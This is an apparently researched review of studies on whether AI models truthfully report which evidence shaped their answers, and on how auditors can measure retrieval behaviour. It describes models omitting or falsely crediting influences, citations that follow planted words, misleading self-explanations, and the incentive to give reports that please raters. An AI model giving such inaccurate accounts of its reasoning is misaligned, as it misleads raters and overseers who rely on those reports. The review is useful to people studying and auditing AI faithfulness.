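Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this into a scoring rule. They gave a model a question along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. If the model gave that answer, they asked again four times without the information. The information counts as influential if the model gives the same answer at most once in those four runs, and as non-influential if it does so at least three times. They left out cases where it did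 so exactly twice. They then compared this result with the model's own statement, which can be wrong in two ways:

- An *omission* is a failure to credit information that changed the answer.
- A *false attribution* credits information that made no difference.

A model can avoid one of these errors by crediting all the evidence and the other by crediting none, so Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is one minus the average of the two error rates. A model that credits everything, nothing or a random selection scores 0.50.

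Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a user's suggestion. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so users could learn very little from its statements about whether a suggestion had influenced it.

Models also do poorly at identifying which documents affected their decisions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. When researchers removed each document in turn, they found that the model had named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions.

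### Training a model to credit what it used

Zhou and colleagues also trained models to name their evidence more accurately, using a method called CREDIT that needs no human labeling. The model answers a question and ends with a line that names the information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then find out which information affected the answer by rerunning the model, removing one piece at a time. They correct the final line where it was wrong, leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged, and train the model on the corrected text.

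The table gives the error rates for user suggestions.

| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

These are small models, and each test included fewer than 100 influential suggestions, so differences of a few points mean little. The overall improvement is large, though, and it didn't clearly make the answers less accurate. The improvement also carried over in part to passages like those a rater might see. On science questions with passages written to argue for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs. Before training, its main fault with these passages was crediting them even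 when it would have given the same answer without them.

The effect of training depends heavily on where it is applied, and also on the range of examples. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, so a rater who sees only the final answer would have gained nothing. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting other kinds of information, such as the output of a software tool.

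Conflicting evidence remains harder. When one piece of information in a prompt pointed to the right answer and another to a wrong one, the trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.79. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it less than 10% of the time.

The removal test can miss a model's reliance on passages that agree with each other. Suppose a model reads ten passages, goes with the majority, and finds that seven support the claim. Removing any one passage leaves at least six of the remaining nine in support, so the answer stays the same and the test labels every passage non-influential. By this standard, "relied on: none" is correct, although the answer depended entirely on the passages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Removing all ten passages together would reveal the dependence, so a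 statement for raters should cover the whole pool.

### Citations that follow four planted words

A citation is also an influence claim, at least as most readers understand it. A *post-rationalized citation* is one the model attached to an answer it hadn't derived from the cited passage. The passage may well support the answer, in which case a rater who reads it will find nothing wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for this. They gave the model five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one sentence of its answer, added them to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers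 added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses other web pages, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that explains its lower rate.

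They also checked what happens without the planted words. In the main test, the baseline is zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original citation. In another version, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited that passage in 100% of its original answers, so citing it somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new ones does not show that the planted words had a large effect.

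Khan and Bhuyan then ran the main test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so more often on all four sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%) was larger than chance would explain. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. This isn't surprising, since the reward never depended on whether a citation was honest. Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so they didn't test how the agents cite when they search for themselves.

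The model's actual rate of post-rationalization is less certain than these percentages suggest. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained some of the claim's words, so citing it could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and haven't checked individual cases by hand. On the other hand, the test can miss a model that answers from memory and then cites the obvious article, because four stray words in the altered passage may not change the citation.

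### What happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare the sources it cites with those it seems to draw on as it writes. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that take in text, images, audio and video. Its tool uses the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the input when it produces the next word. The tool adds up these weights for each passage, image or second of a recording to trace each sentence to its likely sources.

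The researchers tested the tool by hiding parts of the input behind blank text, black frames or silence and measuring how much less probable the model's own answer became. On audio, hiding the sources traced by the tool had 3.1 times the effect of hiding those cited by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after subtracting the effect of hiding random parts. The ratio was 1.7 on documents, and there was no difference on video.

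Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. A developer who asks a model to say which evidence it used may therefore get a different answer from the one it would have given otherwise.

With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited parts of audio clips again mattered less than the traced ones, but the cited documents and video mattered more. The tool worked poorly on that model's documents, so the document result may reflect bad tracing as much as good citing. Outsiders can't run such a check on most commercial systems, because it requires the attention weights.

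van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism that produces a citation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the same question twice, for example what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones made the model cite or stop citing.

Many components contributed to citing, and none was enough on its own to make the model cite, although disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing. An early step detects that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appears in the document, and later layers combine this with other signals. The model's internal representation of the answer, at the point where it writes the answer, was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. The researchers restored over 90% of missing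 citations by strengthening the components they had found, with almost no effect on the answers.

This suggests that the process of citing can be partly separate from the process of answering, and that citing relies on matching names. It would help explain why four planted words can attract a citation, though the experiments used different models. Both models are small by current standards, and the Llama experiment mainly used questions about single facts. Larger models may connect their citations to their answers more closely.

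### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A rater can't look inside the model, but an explanation may be useful to her even if it leaves out much of what happened there. *Counterfactual simulation* is one way to test whether an explanation is useful. A person or another AI model sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. Researchers compare the accuracy of these predictions with and without the explanation.

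In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the new question. Such explanations may be worse for a rater than none, since they make her much more confident but hardly more accurate.

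AI models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more, but they are a poor substitute for people because their predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also used AI predictors, covering 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as medical diagnoses and job turnover. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on reading-comprehension questions.

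| Who predicts | What the predictor sees | Source | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people | GPT-4's explanations | Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | 2 |
| A weaker AI judge | Explanations from three models | Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | about 31 |
| A stronger AI judge | Explanations from three models | Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | about 15 |
| Five AI models | Explanations from 18 models | Mayne and colleagues | 4 to 11 |
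| An AI judge | Explanations written after the answer | Hong and Roth, reading comprehension | 3 to 4 |
| An AI judge | Step-by-step reasoning | Hong and Roth, reading comprehension | 18 to 24 |
| An AI judge | The sentence with the most measured influence | Hong and Roth, reading comprehension | 10 to 17 |

Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18. Most of what the judge learned was therefore about the text and the question rather than about Llama. The sentence that other researchers' software identified as most influential was more helpful than the explanation the model wrote after answering.

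Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, so four men died instead of four women, and it explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Two studies differ on whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap to perfect prediction than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on a different task. When they trained a model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter its behavior, a second model trained on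 the same data predicted the first model's changes just as well. The explanations they trained models to write helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific details that were often wrong.

If the model that gave the answer has little or no private knowledge of how it chose its evidence, raters might learn as much from another model's account or from statistics gathered by outsiders. Neither source would have the same incentive to win the raters' approval.

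### What an influence claim adds to the display ratio

An accurate claim about which passages influenced the answer can help a rater even though it doesn't reveal the selection rule. If the answer depended on all the passages the system found, the answer carries information about the ones she can't see.

Suppose a system reads ten passages, asserts the claim only if at least six support it, and then shows the three most supportive. It will assert the claim with probability 0.633 if the claim is true and 0.047 if it is false. The display ratio is 13.4, and the evaluator's probability that the claim is true should be 0.930. If the system had instead settled on its answer beforehand, without knowing whether it was true, it would show the same three passages, but her probability should be only 0.615. The probabilities differ because only the first system would have answered differently if the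 passages had been different. She could learn whether this was so from an honest influence claim about the whole pool.

If she thinks the two systems equally likely, her probability is 0.709. Suppose the model also reports whether its answer depended on the pool, and is right 80% of the time in either case, which is about the accuracy that the CREDIT training achieved with passages. Her probability rises to 0.814 if the model reports that the answer depended on the pool, and falls to 0.646 if it reports that the answer didn't.

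That is a worthwhile gain for one sentence of reading, but only if the model regularly reports that the evidence made no difference. A system trained on rater approval has an incentive never to do so. If it always reports that its answer depended on the evidence, the report is uninformative and the right figure is still 0.709, but a rater who trusts it as before will say 0.814. Developers could avoid this by rewarding the model for reports that match the reruns, as the CREDIT labels do, instead of reports that please raters. Khan and Bhuyan similarly suggest penalizing a model during training when its citations follow planted words.

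### The missing experiment on selection claims

Evaluators have good reason to test what models report about their selections. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 AI agents that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one item met more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent picked only one of the two. The agents typically picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a website they favored and the better one came from a website they tended to avoid. When the websites were reversed, they picked the worse item only 2% of the time. Changing the website's name on an otherwise identical item also changed how often they picked it. An agent that explained such a choice by saying "this was the best match" would often be wrong.

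Instructions may not correct a model's bias in choosing sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that telling models to avoid bias did little to change which news sources they favored. Different models' biases don't necessarily cancel out either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues had eleven models each choose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty, and the models concentrated on the same narrow group of papers.

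These experiments measured what models choose. A test of selection claims would also ask them why, then check the reasons. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) poses a closely related question in its title, but an experiment that connects such reasons to raters' judgments still seems to be missing. It could go as follows:

1. Researchers give a model a fixed pool of ten passages about a claim, six supporting it and four opposing it, with similar lengths and sources. The model answers, shows three passages and states how it chose them.
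2. They rewrite one of the supporting passages so that it opposes the claim, and change nothing else. They run the model 20 times with each version.
3. They do the same for other features that might matter, such as the name of the source or the passage's place in the list.
4. They compare the features that changed the selection with the ones the model named. A feature that mattered but went unmentioned is an omission, and one that the model named but that made no difference is a false attribution.

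Twenty runs would be enough to detect a strong preference for supporting passages. A system that shows the three most supportive passages, choosing at random among ties, will show a given supporting passage in half of its runs and never show the rewritten version. A system that ignores which side a passage takes will show each version in about 30% of runs, so it has less than a one in a thousand chance of omitting the rewritten one from all 20. The researchers would have to record the model's answer in each run, because a passage that opposes the claim supports the model's answer if the model denies the claim. They would also need to test the search queries separately, because a test with a fixed pool of passages doesn't cover them.

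A model that gives wrong reasons may be unable to report its selection rule, or it may have learned to give reasons that raters like. A method from *Self-Interpretability* (2025) could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers trained models to weigh features of a choice in arbitrary ways, such as preferring condos with low ceilings, and the models could later report those weights without seeing their earlier choices. Further training made the reports more accurate. Researchers could similarly train a model to prefer passages that agree with its answer, ask it how it selects evidence, and ask again after training it on rater approval.

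In the last step, human raters would read the model's account, predict which three passages the model would show from a new pool, and judge whether the claims were true. Other raters would get an account written by a different model, or no account. In the running example, even a perfect account of the rule could raise the share of claims raters judge correctly from 57% to at most 69%.

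## Summaries of retrieval behavior measured from outside

Raters who can't rely on a model's account of its own choices could rely on an auditor who has checked many of its answers, a task that would take each rater too long. The auditor records how often right answers come with convincing passages, such as passages that all support the answer, and how often wrong answers do. She then gives raters the ratio of these two rates, the display ratio. Her counts reflect everything the system did to produce the display, including how it worded its queries.

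Suppose convincing passages accompany 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The display ratio is about 1.58. If 80% of the system's answers are right, the probability that an answer with convincing passages is right is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60} \approx 0.864$$

The auditor should publish the two rates as well as this result, because the share of right answers depends on how hard the questions are. If the same two rates hold on questions where the system is right only half the time, the probability is 0.613.

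### One summary for two fields

Suppose half of the answers are medical and half are political, and 80% of the answers in each field are right. Convincing passages accompany 30% of the wrong medical answers and 90% of the wrong political ones.

| | All answers | Medical | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with convincing passages | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers with convincing passages | 60% | 30% | 90% |
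| Display ratio for convincing passages | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1.06 |
| Probability of being right, convincing passages | 0.864 | 0.927 | 0.809 |
| Probability of being right, unconvincing passages | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.667 |

The pooled summary is wrong in both fields. When the passages are convincing, it makes a rater too doubtful of medical answers and too trusting of political ones. It does more harm when the passages are unconvincing. A rater who sees the pooled figure of 0.333 will reject the answer, but a political answer with unconvincing passages is twice as likely to be right as wrong.

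This is the *reference-class problem*. Any answer belongs to many classes, such as answers about medicine, about drug doses or in Icelandic, and each class may have its own rates. A narrower class fits the answer better but contains fewer checked answers. When one answer in five is wrong, estimating a rate among the wrong answers to within ten percentage points takes about 480 checks per class.

An auditor can compromise by starting each class at the pooled rate and adjusting it as results come in. If she treats the pooled 60% as worth ten observations, and three of the first ten wrong medical answers have convincing passages, her estimate is (6 + 3)/20, or 45%. That is still too high, but it is closer to 30% than the pooled figure is.

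It may also be more useful to divide answers by whether the question concerns a fixed fact or recent news than by topic. Kirsten and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with optional search to name the capitals of 249 countries and territories. It never searched and got every answer right. On queries that were trending that day, it covered only 51% of the relevant concepts, compared with 72% for the version that always searches. It also said the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive when users were searching for his cause of death. A missing source list is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer about recent news, but little reason to doubt one about a fixed fact.

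Whoever defines the classes can make a system look better. A company whose figure for political answers is 0.809 would benefit from publishing only the pooled figure of 0.864. Auditors can prevent this by setting the classes before they see any results.

### What an Icelandic audit found

Some patterns appear only across many answers. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They were preparing it for a referendum, planned for August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume membership talks. One of Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using web search and once using an archive of about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013.

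None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. No single answer could have revealed this, since it may have had good reason to cite something else. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often the system cites RÚV when answering such questions, as long as the system stays the same.

Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, also judged the cited sources. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, or 35%. Most answers cited several sources, so the flags covered only about 10% of citations. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. The most common objections were that the source was partisan or an opinion piece.

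An answer's text was not a reliable guide to the quality of its sources. Reviewers found 90% of answers with flagged sources responsive to the question, compared with 93% of the rest. The shares free of hallucinations were 84% and 92%. Both differences could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the hallucination figures imply that about 67% of answers without hallucinations had no flagged sources, compared with about 48% of answers with hallucinations. This gives a display ratio of about 1.4, so even an expert's approval of every source would be only modest evidence that the answer was sound.

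The researchers also ran the 287 questions a few days apart from the main run, with the same model and search tool and a nearly identical prompt, but required the citations in a structured list. In the main run, 57% of the citations they could match to a surveyed news outlet went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In the rerun, RÚV received 50 citations, and the cited outlets' combined audience matched the political balance of the population. The format, the timing or the way the researchers collected the citations could explain the difference. An accurate summary of one setup would have misdescribed the other.

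The rerun also tested an instruction to prefer websites on a trusted list. Those websites received 21% of citations with the list in the prompt and 12% without it. A rater who knew about the instruction would probably have guessed a much higher figure than 21%, though websites that aren't on the list can still be trustworthy.

### Which way the sources lean

Larger audits have measured the political leaning of cited sources, and their results seem to conflict. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million search results from 243 countries. Compared with ordinary search results, the AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited fewer sources with high credibility ratings and more with low ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's search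 models tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings when checking political claims.

Both findings can be right because the first concerns Google and a broad mix of queries, while the second concerns OpenAI and political fact-checking, where the fact-checking site PolitiFact was a frequent source. The first also compares AI answers with ordinary search, while the second only describes the citations. A rater who applied either finding to the other system could correct in the wrong direction.

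*DeepTRACE* found that research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of debate questions, depending on the agent. GPT-5's research agent gave one-sided answers to questions that approached the same debate from opposite sides. Someone who asks only one of those questions can't see that the framing may have influenced the answer. Goyal and colleagues found that comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of the comments in the discussions but only 0.53% of those Reddit Answers selected. A system that avoids unpopular comments will probably leave out some minority views, though such comments don't necessarily oppose the answer.

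Audits can also miss part of what they are meant to measure. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the sources four search engines cited. Martinez reports that about 16% of the 19,154 pages the researchers could retrieve and classify were AI-generated, and that they couldn't collect 27.1% of the cited addresses. Even if the detector made no mistakes, the AI-generated share of all cited addresses could be anywhere from 12% to 39%.

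None of these audits provides a display ratio, because none compares the sources behind correct answers with those behind incorrect ones. If a system cites right-leaning outlets equally often in both cases, the lean doesn't help raters judge whether an answer is correct. *SourceBench* (2026) comes closer by comparing several measures of source quality with the accuracy of AI systems' answers on a set of reasoning questions. More accurate systems tended to use sources of higher factual quality, as one would expect, but those sources tended to score lower on having accountable, identifiable authors. The second result may well be a coincidence, since the comparison covers so few systems. Still, a measure that sounds like a sign of quality needs testing before raters see it.

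### Statistics that would help

The next table compares three systems from the running example, assuming that half the claims are true. The first shows three passages chosen at random from ten, the second shows the three most supportive of ten, and the third searches for "evidence that" the claim is true and shows all three results.

| | Random three of ten | Best three of ten | Slanted query, all three shown |
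|---|---|---|---|
| Passages shown per answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of found passages that don't support the claim | 55% | 55% | 15% |
| Share of shown passages that don't support the claim | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| True claims shown with three supporting passages | 22% | 99% | 73% |
| False claims shown with three supporting passages | 3% | 62% | 51% |
| Probability that such a claim is true | 0.889 | 0.615 | 0.587 |

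The number of citations per answer doesn't distinguish the systems. Comparing the passages found with those shown reveals the second system's selection, because that system leaves out most of the unsupportive passages it finds. The comparison doesn't reveal the third system's selection, because that system shows everything it finds. Only the rates for true and false claims reveal both kinds of selection, but they are the hardest to measure because someone has to establish which claims are true.

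Source types would help raters if the auditor reported them separately for right and wrong answers, which a list of the most cited websites does not do. For example, if 40% of wrong medical answers relied mainly on commercial health sites, compared with 10% of right ones, a rater could use that difference immediately.

Even a good summary has limited value when a rater compares two answers from the same system to the same question. If both come with convincing passages, the summary gives both the same probability. The summary is more useful when the answers come from different systems, or when only one has convincing passages.

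### Telling users when the evidence changes

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a system could check how stable its retrieval is before writing an answer, and tell the user when repeated runs retrieve substantially different evidence. This signal, unlike a published average, would apply to the user's specific question. But they doubt that users would interpret it correctly. Users might think it means that the answer is uncertain, that the sources disagree or that the system is unreliable, and earlier research has found that displays of uncertainty don't always convey what their designers intended.

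Even a user who understands the signal could draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a true claim has 100 good supporting pages, and the system picks three at random on each run. The evidence will change almost completely every time. If a false claim has only three supporting pages and the system always finds them, its evidence will never change. The signal would warn users about the true claim but not the false one.

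The signal would also appear more often for some subjects than for others. For questions from smaller Reddit communities, two runs retrieved identical posts only 24.6% of the time, much less often than for questions from large ones. This difference may reflect how the search works more than whether the advice is good.

A more useful signal would show whether the conclusion changed, for example that two runs out of five gave the opposite answer. A claim would still pass this check if every run retrieved the same misleading pages. Aral and colleagues propose badges that mark claims on which reputable sources disagree, and cite earlier work in which such signals reduced over-reliance on AI without slowing people down. These badges indicate opposing evidence rather than randomness in the search, but a system that never looks for opposing evidence has no basis for placing them.

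### Who decides which answers are right

The auditor's figures depend on which answers her checkers judge to be right, and the passages that persuade raters may persuade the checkers too. Take 100 answers from the first example. Of the 20 wrong ones, 12 have convincing passages. If the checkers accept six of those 12 as right, they will report that 82 of the 88 answers with convincing passages are right, or 0.932, when the correct figure is 0.864. The audit would then miss the failures that raters most need to know about. Checkers should therefore establish the facts from independent sources before they see the system's passages.

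Experts often disagree as well. In the Icelandic study, only 82 of the 449 reviewed answers (including answers from the archive) had more than one reviewer. Those reviewers agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on just six answers. Einarsson and colleagues therefore treat the flags as individual judgments. They also acknowledge that EU specialists' views on membership may influence which sources they distrust.

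AI judges can check far more answers than people can, but they can fail seriously even when their measured accuracy is high. Martinez describes one audit that found about 11% of claims insufficiently supported and used an automated checker with a measured accuracy of 95.6%. With 11% of claims unsupported, a checker that approved every claim would be about 89% accurate. Martinez recommends reporting how often a judge catches bad claims and how often it wrongly rejects good ones, using a sample that people have also checked. The judge should also come from a different model family than the system under test.

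An audit that asks only questions with settled answers would avoid many disputes and be more reliable, but it could cover the wrong class of questions. The web may contain far more support for false claims about a live political dispute than about a settled historical fact.

### When a summary expires

A summary can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing. Aral and colleagues sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were the same, the cause must lie mainly with Google's system or policies. They link the change to the new US administration's opposition to moderating Covid misinformation, but two measurements a year apart can't establish that. AI answers about Covid also showed references 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects, so a summary for all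 subjects would have overstated how often Covid answers showed them.

Like a developer's own disclosure, each summary needs a date, and it needs a new measurement after every known update to the AI. It should also describe the exact setup, because the citations in the Icelandic study changed between two nearly identical setups.

Repeating an audit should take less work than the first run. If the questions have short, settled answers, the auditor can reuse them and judge only the new responses and passages. She should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't tune the system to them. She should also watch for changes that the summary itself causes, as with any disclosure that raters use.

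### Who could run the audit

Universities, journalists and consumer groups could measure the display ratio using only access to the product and a way to check answers. Comparing the passages a system found with those it showed usually requires the company's logs. Outside assessors who recently began working inside two of the largest AI companies may be able to get those logs.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine alignment,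 safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The assessors' published plans focus on other risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviors such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Neither plan mentions how search products choose their passages, though selecting evidence to win approval is arguably a mild form of manipulation.

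An assessor's report may also be selective if the company controls what the assessor sees or can publish. Apollo's agreement partly addresses this by allowing Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. An assessor who already had access to search logs could compare the passages found with those shown without establishing which claims are true, so the comparison would add relatively little work.
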